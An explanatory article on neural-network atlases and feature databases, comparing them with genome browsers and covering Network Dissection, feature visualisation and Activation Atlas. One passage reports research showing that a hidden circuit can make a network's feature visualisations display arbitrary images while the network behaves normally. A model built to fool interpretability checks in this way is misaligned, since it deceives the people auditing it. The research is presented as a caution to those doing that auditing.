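# Browsable atlases and feature databases for neural networks: from genome browsers and Activation Atlas to Neuronpedia

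## Genome browsers and the parts of a neural network

A browsable atlas of a neural network is a searchable collection of pages or maps that show what the network's internal components respond to and, in many cases, how they affect its output. Researchers began to publish such collections for image-recognition networks in the late 2010s. Neuronpedia, a website started in 2023, offers them for language models. A visitor enters a component's number, or a word such as "sarcasm", and gets a page with the passages of text that activate the component most, some statistics and usually a short label. The visitor can form an idea of what the component does in about a minute, but cannot tell from the page alone whether that idea is right.

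Biologists have used a similar tool, the genome browser, for twenty-five years. It also gives anyone with an internet connection access to an enormous amount of partly understood material, and biologists have had time to find out how much they can learn by looking at it.

### One sequence, many tracks

The human genome is a string of about three billion letters (A, C, G and T), which is too long to be useful as plain text, as the *Genome Browser User Guide* from the University of California, Santa Cruz (UCSC) points out. A genome browser is a website that draws any stretch of the string as a horizontal line, at any scale from a whole chromosome to single letters, and stacks beneath it what researchers know or suspect about that stretch. Two of the oldest are UCSC's browser and Ensembl, which the European Bioinformatics Institute runs near Cambridge. *The Ensembl genome database project* (Hubbard,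 Barker and colleagues, 2002) describes Ensembl as a framework "to organise biology around the sequences of large genomes".

Genome browsers depend on a shared coordinate system. Biologists agree on one assembled genome, the reference sequence, and give every letter in it an address made of a chromosome and a number. *The UCSC Genome Browser database* (Haeussler, Zweig et al., 2018) describes an annotation as a small rectangle with a start and an end, such as chr10:123,400–123,499. Annotations of one kind make up a track. Separate tracks show, for example, known genes, genes predicted by a program, and places where mouse DNA matches human DNA.

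Kent, Sugnet and colleagues (2002), in *The Human Genome Browser at UCSC*, explain that the browser's tracks are connected only by the underlying sequence, so a new track can be added without changing the others. Laboratories can therefore display their results along the same sequence without coordinating with one another. In 2002 outside groups supplied half of the browser's 31 tracks, and by 2018, as Haeussler and colleagues report, around 60 groups had public collections of their own. Users can also share a view by link. In Kent and colleagues' example, the web address contains the position, the version of the genome and the location of the user's own track file, so a colleague who opens it sees the same stretch with the same annotations.

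One early use of genome browsers was finding genes missing from existing lists. Kent and colleagues show a stretch between two well-studied genes, HOXA1 and HOXA2, where RNA fragments indicate that cells are copying the DNA, although no gene is listed there. No single track is reliable enough to identify such genes. Genscan, a program that predicts genes from the DNA letters alone, covered 86 percent of the known protein-coding letters but also predicted many false genes. Matches with pufferfish DNA covered only 37 percent but were more selective. They were 92 times as dense in coding regions as in the whole genome, compared with 52 times for Genscan. When both tracks mark the same region, a biologist has better reason to suspect a gene there than when only one does. Browsers can also be built quickly. According to the 2021 edition of *The UCSC Genome Browser database*, UCSC had a browser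 for the SARS-CoV-2 genome online within weeks of learning of the outbreak.

### From a variant to an experiment

A study of brain cancer shows how biologists get from data on a screen to a laboratory experiment, and how many candidates they discard along the way. Ali, Patro and colleagues (2020), in *A functional variant on 20q13.33 related to glioma risk alters enhancer activity*, started from a genetic comparison of 12,496 people with glioma and 18,190 without, which had found that a single-letter variant on chromosome 20 was more common among the patients. A variant flagged this way is seldom the cause, because neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together. Here, 120 other variants, spread over about 116,000 letters, tended to be inherited with the flagged one, which was not in any known functional element in the relevant brain tissue.

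Ali and colleagues opened the region in the UCSC browser and laid the 120 variants over tracks of two chemical marks. These marks tend to occur on enhancers, stretches of DNA that raise the activity of genes, sometimes from a distance. The team kept only the four stretches that held at least one of the variants and carried the marks in at least two relevant datasets.

After using the browser, the team copied each of the four stretches with both versions of its variant and placed the copies in front of a gene for luciferase, the enzyme that makes fireflies glow. They put these into two lines of glioblastoma cells and measured the light. One stretch showed no enhancer activity. Two worked as enhancers, but equally well with either version of the variant. Only the fourth stretch's activity depended on the version of its variant, which is called rs3761124. The team then cut this enhancer out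 of the cells' own DNA with the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9, and the activity of several nearby genes changed.

The four places that looked alike on the screen turned out to be three different things, and one of them did what the hypothesis required. A single case is little evidence of how often candidates hold up, but other searches can produce many of them. *Enhancer variants* cites a survey of 71 regions linked to breast cancer in which 921 variants overlapped putative enhancers. Overlap narrows the list but does not identify the cause. *Hooked Up from a Distance* explains that finding a risk variant inside an enhancer that connects to a gene does not, in principle, show that the gene has a role in the disease, because researchers must still show an effect on the gene in suitable cells. Researchers often assign an enhancer to the nearest gene, but *Enhancers and chromatin structures*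 warns that the enhancer sometimes regulates a different one.

Hypothesis generation means finding a claim worth testing, and confirmation means testing it. In *Translating GWAS in rheumatic disease*, mapping data yield an informed hypothesis and gene editing tests it. *Mapping MAVE data for use in human genomics applications* describes a useful intermediate step, in which users notice an apparent connection between two tracks and then check it with the Table Browser, a UCSC tool that exports the same annotations as data. A count over the whole genome can show that a pattern is more than an accident of the region on screen, but it cannot show that one thing causes the other.

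Testing a claim also requires evidence other than the evidence that suggested it. With 120 variants and dozens of tracks, some striking overlap will occur by chance, and examining that overlap more closely provides no independent evidence.

Some ways of confirming an enhancer also give stronger evidence than others. The luciferase test examines a fragment outside its normal surroundings, whereas cutting the enhancer out of a living cell shows what the cell does without it. Biologists can now run the second kind of test on many candidates at once. *Functional interrogation of candidate cis-regulatory elements at the LDLR locus* (Leix, Serrano-Zayas and colleagues, 2026) used CRISPR to disrupt candidate regulatory elements in place around LDLR, a gene important in heart disease, and found 25 regions with a significant effect on the gene's activity.

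### Inherited errors and a single reference

A track looks the same whether the data behind it are good or bad, and much of that data is derived from older data. *The Ensembl gene annotation system* describes Ensembl's standard method for finding genes in a new genome, which aligns known proteins and RNA sequences to it, so the result depends on what people have already sequenced. Yates, Austine-Orimoloye and colleagues (2025), in *Ensembl 2026*, report that Ensembl annotated 464 human genome copies, from 232 people, entirely by projecting one existing gene set onto them. This is efficient, and hard to avoid at that scale, but a misplaced gene boundary in the source set can end up in every copy.

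*The Vertebrate Genome Annotation browser 10 years on* describes curators' early hope that software might replace manual annotation once the human reference was complete. By 2004 it was clear that combining manual and automatic annotation worked better, so manual curation continued. Annotation of less popular organisms still has large gaps. *BeetleAtlas 2* (2026), a resource on the flour beetle, finds significant shortcomings in both of the gene sets that beetle researchers use. As a partial remedy, it suggests showing the raw RNA readings beside the official gene models, so that readers can see where a model disagrees with the evidence. The UCSC browser does something similar for human genes. Haeussler and colleagues explain that it displays two mappings of the same gene sequences, one from UCSC and one from the US National Center for Biotechnology Information, because the places where they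 differ may be informative.

A shared reference also creates problems. In the early years, UCSC assembled a new version roughly every three months, which shifted the coordinates of genes and occasionally put a chunk of sequence on a different chromosome. To help users find their place again, Kent and colleagues added a button that took letters from the beginning, middle and end of the current window and searched for them in the other version. Today, most users stay with old versions. *The UCSC Genome Browser database* (Casper, Speir and colleagues, 2025) reports over 28,000 genome assemblies on the site, yet the great majority of users work with two human versions from 2009 and 2013. A complete human sequence has been available since 2022, but fewer people use it because it has far fewer annotations, and UCSC gives most of its annotation effort to the versions people use. A new tool, QuickLift,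 is meant to break this cycle by copying annotation tracks from one assembly to another, but it works only where someone has already aligned the two.

### Neurons, features and superposition

A neural network is a long calculation in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and passes a new list to the next. One number in the new list is the output of one neuron, the smallest computing unit of the network. The neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight that training has set, adds up the results and applies a simple function, for example one that turns every negative total into zero. In symbols, a neuron with inputs x₁, x₂, … and weights w₁, w₂, … outputs

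a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b),

where b is a constant that training also sets. The number a is the neuron's activation on that input. The activations of a whole layer, written as one list, form the layer's activation vector.

A network's weights are fixed after training, even though its activations change with every image or sentence, so each neuron has something like a position on a chromosome. "Layer 12, neuron 830" refers to the same unit in every copy of the network.

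The simplest way to learn what a neuron responds to is to run a large dataset through the network and look at the items that activate the neuron most, called its top-activating examples. For image networks, the results have encouraged a simple view, which *Summit* (2019) describes as a common belief, that neurons in early layers detect edges and textures, and neurons in later layers detect parts and whole objects such as faces. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues also traced the connections between neurons and described a dog-head detector built from detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue. The idea that one unit might represent one concept predates this work. *ConceptTracer* (2026) links it to the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother.

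Some neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things, and researchers call these polysemantic. Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a summary of *Zoom In*, mentions an example in which cars and dogs share neurons. A page for such a neuron can be accurate without giving the reader a single name for it. If there were no polysemantic neurons, an atlas would need one page per neuron and little theory.

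Researchers have responded by studying features instead of single neurons. The activations of a layer with n neurons form a vector with n entries, which is a point in an n-dimensional space where each neuron is one axis. A feature is a direction in this space, along an axis or between axes, that researchers take to represent one property of the input. The simplest way to measure how strongly a feature is present is to multiply each entry of the activation vector by the matching entry of the feature's direction and add up the products.

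Why would a network use directions that cut across its neurons? One answer is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. A layer of two neurons, whose activations may be negative, is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose it has to represent three properties of a picture, and gives each a direction 120 degrees from the other two:

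| Property in the picture | Activation of neuron 1 | Activation of neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| car | −0.97 | 0.26 |
| lettering | 0.26 | −0.97 |

If the picture contains only a dog, the reading along the dog direction is 1 and the readings along the other two are −0.5. Setting negative readings to zero then gives exactly the right answer. If the picture contains a dog and a car, the readings for both fall to 0.5, which is still usable. If all three properties are present, the activations cancel to zero and none of the properties can be recovered. The scheme therefore works best when few properties occur together, which is plausible for most of what a network has to represent.

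The same table shows how polysemantic neurons could arise. Neuron 2 activates positively for both dogs and cars, even though the dog and car features each have one clear meaning. The table also shows a weakness of top-activating examples. If each picture contains only one thing, the top of neuron 2's list will contain only dogs, and a reader of its page would never learn that the neuron also responds to cars.

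Superposition remains a hypothesis about real networks, though it has some support. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) found directions off the neuron axes that were more interpretable than single neurons, both in image networks and in the visual cortex. Superposition predicts this, but the evidence is limited because a direction that people find easy to interpret may not be one the network uses. According to the paper, interpretability is also usually judged by inspecting examples by hand.

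Researchers usually find the directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few features from a large learned list. Neuronpedia centres on such features rather than on the model's own neurons, as *ConceptTracer* notes.

### Looking up, searching and surveying

People open these databases with different purposes, and an error in the pages does different damage to each.

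Some visitors already know which gene or neuron they want to look up. A biologist has a gene name from a paper and wants its details page, or an interpretability researcher has a neuron number from an experiment and wants to know what else excites that neuron. For a lookup like this, only that one page has to be right, but it also has to have something on it. Haeussler and colleagues mention SNPedia, a wiki of human genetic variants with 107,000 pages, of which only about 5,000 contain text that a person typed. UCSC made a separate track for those pages.

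Other users know what they want but not where it is, so they search. A genome browser lets them search by name or paste in a stretch of DNA to find the places that match it. The sequence search works even on DNA that nobody has named, but the text search finds only what somebody has already named. Searching a model's features for "deception" has the same weakness as the text search. A hit shows only that a feature's page contains the word, and an empty result may just mean that the labels are poor.

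A survey of the whole can reveal patterns that looking up individual entries would miss. When Kent and colleagues display all of chromosome 17 in a single window, two large stretches with hardly any genes are obvious at once. But the totals in a survey depend partly on the annotation. Yates and colleagues report that when Ensembl added new data to its human regulatory annotation, the number of unclassified regions of open DNA fell from 19,029 to 7,541, and most of the difference became enhancers, although the genome had not changed. Anyone measuring what share of a model's features concern computer code, for example, will face the same difficulty, with less agreement on what counts as a feature.

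### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Other comparisons are in circulation. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, likens the study of networks to reverse engineering a compiled computer program. A chapter of the interview in Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, with Eric Ho of the interpretability company Goodfire, bears the title "Analogy to the Human Genome Project". The likeness to a genome browser is one of structure, and for the neurons of one fixed model it is close. Each neuron has a permanent address. Examples, statistics and labels from unconnected groups can all attach to that address, and a link can take a colleague straight to the page. (In at least one project the two kinds of browser meet: Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* displays the features of a DNA model for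 100 bacterial genomes.)

Neighbours on a chromosome often have something to do with each other, which is why genome browsers draw tracks along a line. In an ordinary neural network layer, however, neuron 830 has no special relation to neuron 831. Swapping the two, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what the network computes. Because the numbers only identify the neurons, a map of neurons has to base its distances on something else, such as how similarly the neurons behave.

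Two models also share no coordinates, because neurons within a layer can be swapped without changing the output. Nothing in training makes a dog-head detector land in the same position twice, even in two networks of identical design. Human genomes, by contrast, are similar enough to align letter by letter. When Ensembl carried its regulatory annotation over from one human assembly to an older one, fewer than 1 percent of the features failed to transfer. Two networks have no such sequence to align, so researchers must match components by what they do and argue for each match. *Zoom In* claims that analogous features form across different models, but according to the Dynamically Typed summary, it gives substantive evidence only for its other two claims, on features and on circuits. If the claim is true, features in one model have counterparts in another, as a mouse gene may have a human counterpart,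 but the models still lack a common numbering.

Learned features have less stable identifiers than neurons. A gene-prediction program annotates a sequence that already exists, and a bad prediction doesn't change that sequence. A sparse autoencoder produces both the features and their numbering, so a feature's number is only its position in the list that one autoencoder learned from one layer of one model. Another autoencoder trained on the same layer produces a new list. There is no reason for feature 4,000 in the new list to match feature 4,000 in the old one, and perhaps no feature in the new list matches it well. No organization maintains a reference list of a model's features that could be used to correct other lists, and a link to a feature page means little unless it also identifies the model, the layer and the autoencoder.

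Candidates found by browsing are easier to test in a neural network than in biology. Ali and colleagues needed cell cultures and repeated measurements on separate days to test four candidates. A researcher can test a feature by changing the activations while the model runs and observing the effect on the output, often on the same afternoon as the browsing.

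## Vision networks, 2017 to 2019: labelled neurons and Activation Atlas

People could watch the neurons of an image network at work before anyone had a good way to catalogue them. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) released a program that displays each layer's activations live while a network processes webcam video. They found that watching the activations change built useful intuitions about how such networks work. But the user still has to decide what each neuron responds to, and a single layer can have hundreds of neurons, so a catalogue needs entries that nobody has to write by hand.

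### Labelling neurons by overlap

Image networks of this period were mostly convolutional, meaning that a neuron applies the same weights to every patch of the picture. It therefore outputs a small grid of activations instead of one number. This grid is called an activation map, and it shows where in the picture the neuron responds. If a neuron responds to lamps, the high values in its map should lie on the lamps.

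Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, turned this expectation into a score. They merged several existing datasets into Broden, whose pictures have labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. Most of the labels apply to single pixels, and a pixel can have several. For example, a pixel on a black cat's leg has the labels cat, leg and black.

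The team ran all the Broden pictures through a network and recorded the activations of each neuron k at every position. For each neuron they set a threshold, T_k, that only 0.5 percent of its activations exceed. They then enlarged each activation map to the size of its picture and kept the pixels at or above the threshold, which form the neuron's mask, M_k. If L_c is the region labelled as concept c, the score is the intersection over union (IoU):

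IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k ∩ L_c| / Σ |M_k ∪ L_c|

The bars denote pixel counts, and the sums run over all pictures that have labels of the same type as c. Suppose a neuron's mask covers 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 2,000, and 300 pixels belong to both. The union is 2,700 pixels, and the IoU is 300/2,700, or about 0.11. Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector for a concept if the IoU was above 0.04. If several concepts passed, they labelled the neuron with the highest-scoring one.

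That cut-off is low. At an IoU of 0.04, a mask and a labelled region of equal size share less than 8 percent of their area. The cut-off is low partly because the mask keeps only one position in 200, so it cannot cover a concept that fills a large part of many pictures. The best detectors score much higher. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the same method, reports detectors for buses and airplanes with IoUs above 0.25. Moving the cut-off changes how many detectors each network has, but not the networks' ranking by that number.

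To check the labels, the team showed people 15 pictures for each neuron, with the most strongly activating patches highlighted, and asked whether a given phrase described most of the patches. The neurons came from a scene-recognition version of AlexNet, a network with five convolutional layers. The comparison included only neurons that people had already been able to describe.

| AlexNet layer | Neurons people could describe | Of these, colours | Of these, objects | Human-written labels accepted | Automatic labels accepted |
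|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 36 | 2 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 45 | 22 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 44 | 109 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 19 | 127 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 12 | 114 | 91% | 71% |

The shift from colours to objects supports the common belief about early and late layers. But even in layer 5, where the method works best, raters accepted automatic labels for only about 140 of the 256 neurons (last column).

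Some of the failures come from the vocabulary. If a neuron responds to something that has no label in Broden, it gets a poor score or the nearest available label. People described one neuron as "horizontal lines", but the program labelled it "crosswalk". A single label is also incomplete when a neuron responds to more than one kind of thing. In GoogLeNet, a larger network, Zhou and colleagues found one neuron that responds to horses and dogs, and another that responds to white ellipsoids and jets.

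Labelling every neuron makes it possible to survey whole networks and compare them, and these comparisons depend less on the quality of any one label. Networks trained to recognise scenes contained more distinct detectors than networks trained to recognise objects, perhaps because recognising a scene involves recognising several objects. A network trained to add colour to grey pictures had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense, since its input had no colour. When Zhou and colleagues took a network trained on objects and trained it further on scenes, only 139 of the 256 neurons in its last convolutional layer kept their label. One neuron switched from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls. A neuron's atlas entry may therefore be out of date after further training, even though its position in the network is the same.

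### Rotating the axes

Earlier researchers had reported that random combinations of neurons looked as meaningful as single neurons. If that were true, the choice to catalogue single neurons would be arbitrary, because countless combinations would serve equally well.

Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the activation space. A rotation replaces the neurons with directions that mix them, while leaving all distances unchanged. For example, if one neuron responds to lamps and another to dogs, a 45-degree rotation replaces their activations with the sum and the difference of the two, each divided by √2. Both new values depend on lamps and dogs, but the next layer can recover the original activations by reversing the rotation, so the network's output need not change.

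The team applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons of AlexNet's last convolutional layer and repeated the dissection. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two versions of AlexNet, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and found a drop in both. To test whether a network can learn from rotated activations, they also froze the lower layers and retrained the upper ones. Accuracy was 51.7 percent with the rotation and 51.9 percent without it. Training therefore seems to align some concepts with single neurons, although the network could be about as accurate without this alignment.

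This comparison is a good reason to make pages for neurons, but it covers only random directions. Directions chosen by a search may still be better, as *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* later found.

The experiment also showed that top pictures can mislead people who browse. The top pictures for one random combination of neurons consistently showed heads, but over the whole dataset the combination's IoU for heads was lower than that of the best single neuron. A visitor who saw only the top pictures would have had no reason to prefer either one.

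### Switching neurons off

A high IoU shows that a neuron's activation coincides with a concept, but not that the network uses the neuron. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) addressed this problem in generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn a list of random numbers into a realistic picture.

The first step was much the same as before, except that a separate program marked the objects, since nobody had labelled the generated pictures. Then the team intervened on sets of neurons. They forced the activations to zero, which researchers call ablation, or set them to a fixed high value. For a set of neurons U and a concept c, they defined the average causal effect as

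δ(U → c) = E[s_c(x_on)] − E[s_c(x_off)],

where s_c measures how much of the picture shows c, x_on and x_off are the pictures with the neurons forced on and off, and E is the average over pictures and positions. Most objects turned out to depend on more than one neuron. Because there are far too many possible sets to try them all, the team gave each neuron an adjustable degree of intervention and used optimisation to find a small set with a large effect.

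Switching off 20 of 512 neurons removed most of the people, curtains or windows from generated conference rooms, depending on the 20 chosen. Tables and chairs only got smaller. The team guesses that the network has learned to treat chairs as a defining part of a conference room. Forcing "door" neurons on in pictures of churches produced doors that suited the building's style, but never in the sky or on a tree, so later layers can evidently block the neurons' effect. A reader could not have predicted these results from a page that lists only what a neuron responds to.

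The same paper gives a simple example of browsing that led to a tested result. Some generated pictures had ugly artefacts. In about ten minutes, one person looked through the top ten pictures for each of the 512 neurons in a layer and picked out 20 neurons whose pictures showed the artefacts. Switching off these neurons lowered the pictures' Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure of how far generated pictures are from real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random neurons left it at 43.17, so removing just any 20 neurons would not have helped. Human judges preferred the repaired pictures to the originals 72.4 percent of the time, compared with 49.9 percent for pictures made with the random neurons switched off. These scores come from pictures in which the suspect neurons were highly active, so the model's average picture would improve less.

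Bau and colleagues also compared the automatic labels with words people wrote after looking at a neuron's top pictures. People who saw one neuron's top 20 pictures called it "sofa". The program called it "ceiling" because it counted over 1,000 pictures, and the neuron often responded to ceilings in the pictures beyond the first 20.

### Synthesising an image for a neuron

Top-activating examples have another weakness, which is that everything in a picture comes along with the part that matters. If a neuron's top pictures all show boats on water, it may respond to boats, to water or to both. Feature visualisation avoids this by making a new image. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, explain the method, which starts from random noise. A computer calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation a, and then changes all pixels slightly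 in the direction that raises it:

new image = old image + (step size) × ∂a/∂(image)

After many repetitions, the image should contain what excites the neuron and little else.

This simple version produces an image full of fine-grained noise that activates the neuron strongly but that people can't interpret. To reduce this noise, researchers can penalise fine detail, although this also suppresses real edges. They can also shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before every step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. A third option is to train another model on real photographs and use it to restrict the search to plausible images. This gives the most realistic results, but makes it hard to tell which parts come from the neuron and which from the second model.

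A single optimised image can still mislead. For one GoogLeNet neuron, the image looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When Olah and his co-authors generated several images and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron responds mainly to fur. They checked this against real pictures and found it broadly right. One picture that activated the neuron showed a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur. For a polysemantic neuron, the same procedure produced images of cats, foxes and cars.

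Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) raised a more basic objection in *Don't trust your eyes*, which is that feature visualisations can be faked. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1, another name for GoogLeNet, that distinguishes natural images from the unnatural ones that occur during optimisation. A neuron with this circuit behaves normally on photographs, but its feature visualisation can be made to show anything, such as the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. Anyone who browses visualisations of someone else's network therefore has to trust that the person who trained it did not tamper with it.

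Geirhos and colleagues also found problems in networks that had not been tampered with. For each InceptionV1 output class, they compared how the network processes photographs of that class and the synthetic image of it. In the first two thirds of the layers, activations for crocodile photographs were about as similar to those for the synthetic crocodile as to those for pictures of unrelated things. Activations for the photographs and the synthetic image became more similar only in later layers. This weakens the claim that a visualisation explains how the network processes photographs, even when the visualisation looks right.

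They also looked for neurons that never activate on any image in ImageNet, the networks' training dataset. InceptionV1 had none, but ResNet-50 had 156, or 0.69 percent, and their visualisations looked as reasonable as any others. According to Geirhos and colleagues, such cases show that neither feature visualisation nor Network Dissection can establish what a neuron does, because that also depends on its outgoing connections. But they don't regard feature visualisation as a dead end. From 2020, researchers separately studied whether people can use the images to predict what a neuron will respond to.

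### Building Activation Atlas

Networks seldom use a neuron in isolation, so a collection of pages about single neurons tells a reader little about which neurons activate together. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) set out to show the combinations of activations that actually occur.

Activation Atlas used InceptionV1, a network that sorts pictures into 1,000 classes. At each layer, the network produces one activation vector for every patch of a picture. The researchers ran a million randomly chosen ImageNet pictures through the network and kept one vector from a random position in each, avoiding the edges. For a layer with 512 neurons, the result is a million points in a 512-dimensional space.

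A program then arranged these points on a plane, with similar vectors close together. The team laid a grid over the plane, averaged the vectors in each cell, and used feature visualisation to synthesise one image for each average. The atlas looks like a large mosaic of small pictures, whose sizes can vary with the number of vectors in each cell.

Synthesising an image for an average vector v is a little different from doing so for one neuron. The obvious objective is the dot product h · v, where h is the activation vector that the image under construction produces. But the dot product can grow simply because h gets longer, even if it points in the wrong direction. Carter and colleagues therefore multiplied it by a power of the cosine of the angle between h and v, which gives

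(h · v)^(n+1) / (|h| |v|)^n.

Take n = 1 and v = (1, 0), so that the target is activity in the first neuron only:

| Activation vector h | h · v | (h · v)² / (\|h\| \|v\|) |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 3 | 2.12 |
| (2.5, 0) | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The plain dot product gives a higher score to the first vector, although half of its activity is in the wrong neuron. The modified objective gives a higher score to the second, which points in exactly the right direction. The team also found that rescaling the activation space so that activations are spread equally in all directions can improve the images, though they say they don't fully understand why.

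Each cell also gets a label, the name of the class that it supports most. Before the network turns its results into probabilities, it has a raw score for every class, called a logit. The attribution of an activation vector h to class c is

h · ∇_h logit_c = Σ_i h_i × (∂logit_c / ∂h_i).

The attribution is the sum of each neuron's activation multiplied by the rate at which increasing it would raise the class's score. With activations of 2 and 1 and rates of 0.5 and −0.3, the attribution is 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7. Each cell's label comes from the average attribution over all the vectors in the cell. In the last layer before the output, where the score depends linearly on the activations, the attribution is the actual contribution. In earlier layers it estimates the kind of effect that *GAN Dissection* measured directly by switching neurons off, and it can be wrong if the rate changes as the activations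 fall to zero. Carter and colleagues warn that labels in early layers are fairly arbitrary.

In the atlas of a middle layer, animal heads blend into fur, then into legs standing on different kinds of ground, then into sand and water. Text is on the opposite side, and fruit is sorted mostly by colour. Very few ImageNet classes are about people, but the atlas has a region for them, where the labels are for things people use or wear, such as "hammer" and "bow tie". Skin colour in these images is rather uniform, which the team suspects reflects the training data.

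Comparing layers shows how the network combines concepts. Sand and water have separate cells in the middle layer, and both support the class "sandbar". In a later layer, one cell contains both. An atlas can also highlight only the cells that support one class. For "fireboat", these cells show windows, cranes and water, but the windows support "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat". The network might therefore distinguish the two classes by whether the image contains water or buildings.

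### From 512 dimensions to two

One of two programs, t-SNE or UMAP, lays out an atlas. Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published t-SNE in 2008. It converts the distances between points into probabilities that one point would be picked as another's neighbour, then arranges the points on a plane so that the probabilities there match the original ones as closely as possible. UMAP, from 2018, links each point to its nearest neighbours, then arranges the points on a plane to keep linked points together and push others apart. Carter and colleagues used UMAP for the full atlases but usually got better results with t-SNE for atlases of a single class, perhaps because those contain less data.

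Neither program can avoid distortion. In a space of 512 dimensions, 513 points can all be equally far from one another, but on a plane only three can, so a flat picture of those 513 points has to place some pairs closer together than others even though the data contains no such difference. Both programs give priority to near neighbours, so the distance between two far-apart regions of an atlas means little. They also adjust to how densely the points are packed, which makes the width of a gap and the area of a region unreliable.

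Carter and colleagues drew paths on the finished atlas along which the number of fruits seems to increase, or one person becomes a crowd. They point out that nobody knows what these paths look like in the original space. A smooth sequence of images therefore only suggests that the network encodes number, and confirming this would need a separate test.

Two vectors may land in the same cell without being close in the original space, and their average may then be unlike anything a real picture produces. For example, averaging (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives (0.5, 0.5), and the image for that cell would show a mixture that never occurred. Clustering the vectors before flattening them would keep each average close to real data, but the team tried several clustering methods and found the images subjectively worse and harder to interpret. The grid also lets a user zoom in while everything stays in place.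 Choosing the grid partly for its better-looking images is reasonable for a tool meant for exploration, but those images may not be more accurate.

### A baseball and a great white shark

The best-known finding from Activation Atlas came from comparing two classes. Carter and colleagues collected the activations that support "grey whale" or "great white shark" and arranged them from left to right by which class they support more. One image on the shark side looked like a baseball, and its strongest attributions were to kinds of ball, with "baseball" first.

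Carter (2019), in a post of the same title on Google's research blog, treats this as a hint that the network may use the same combination of neurons for the red stitching on a white baseball and the teeth and pink mouth of a shark, which look alike. If so, adding a baseball to a picture of a grey whale should make the network more likely to classify it as a "great white shark", a mistake no person would make.

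The team pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's top answer changed to "great white shark". When they enlarged the ball, the answer became "baseball". Another comparison had suggested that the network uses its steam locomotive detectors to help recognise a scuba diver's air tank, and adding a locomotive to a picture of a snorkeller had a similar effect.

These tests confirm a surprising prediction about the output, which the atlas alone could not do. They are weaker evidence about the mechanism, because the baseball might have changed the answer in some other way. A stricter test would suppress the suspected combination of neurons and check whether the baseball still changes the answer.

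One photograph also proves little, so the team tried sets of ten patches on 1,000 ImageNet training images from the relevant class. On average, a patch changed the answer to the intended class in about 2 of 5 images. When the team chose the best of the four corners and the most effective size for each patch, the figure rose to about 1 in 2. The first figure is a fairer guide to how well the hypotheses predict, because the second counts only the best of several attempts. The team also pasted in patches of random noise to check that the original patches weren't working merely by covering part of the animal or object.

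OpenAI, which developed the atlas with researchers at Google, gives figures that seem to disagree with these. It reports that adding noodles to a picture of a frying pan makes the network classify it as a wok 45 percent of the time, and that some other patches succeed up to 93 percent of the time. Neither account explains the difference, but OpenAI is probably quoting results for individual patches, while the article is quoting averages. If ten patches average 40 percent and one of them reaches 93, the other nine average about 34. Since 93 percent is the rate for the best patch in a selection, someone who finds a new suspicious image in an atlas should expect a success rate closer to the average.

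The baseball just happens to resemble part of a shark, but the team suspects that noodles appear with woks more often than with frying pans in the training pictures. OpenAI considers the noodles the more interesting case, because a network that relies on something that merely accompanies the right answer could also treat groups of people unfairly.

Carter and colleagues acknowledge that the method is limited as an attack. Many comparisons reveal no such patch, they tested only one model, and computer-optimised patches work far more reliably. They add that a more systematic search would probably use a different approach. The atlas contributed the idea of looking for these confusions.

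### What an atlas leaves out

An atlas can only show activations that occur in its sample. The team found that 100,000 vectors were often enough instead of a million, but a larger sample doesn't help if it has the wrong kind of pictures. For example, an atlas made from ImageNet won't show how the network responds to X-rays. The network may also represent a concept that the atlas lacks, because the sampled pictures may not have included it.

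The atlas also doesn't show how activation vectors are built up from parts. A few hundred neurons can combine in far more ways than any map could display, so the atlas shows only sampled combinations. A reader cannot combine the "sand" part of one cell with the "fur" part of another to see the result. A cell's image also doesn't show which neurons contributed to it, or which of them pushed against a class instead of supporting it. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, address part of this gap with an "attribution atlas", which maps the different ways in which images excite or inhibit a single feature. They focus on images that do both at once, but note that interference from superposition can produce the same pattern.

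UMAP and t-SNE can also give different maps of the same vectors, and either map can change considerably with the method's parameters. The grid size is an arbitrary choice, like the bin width of a histogram, and if the cells are too large, averaging can hide an important group of activations. Making an atlas takes between several minutes and several hours, so users can try other settings and see whether a pattern still appears.

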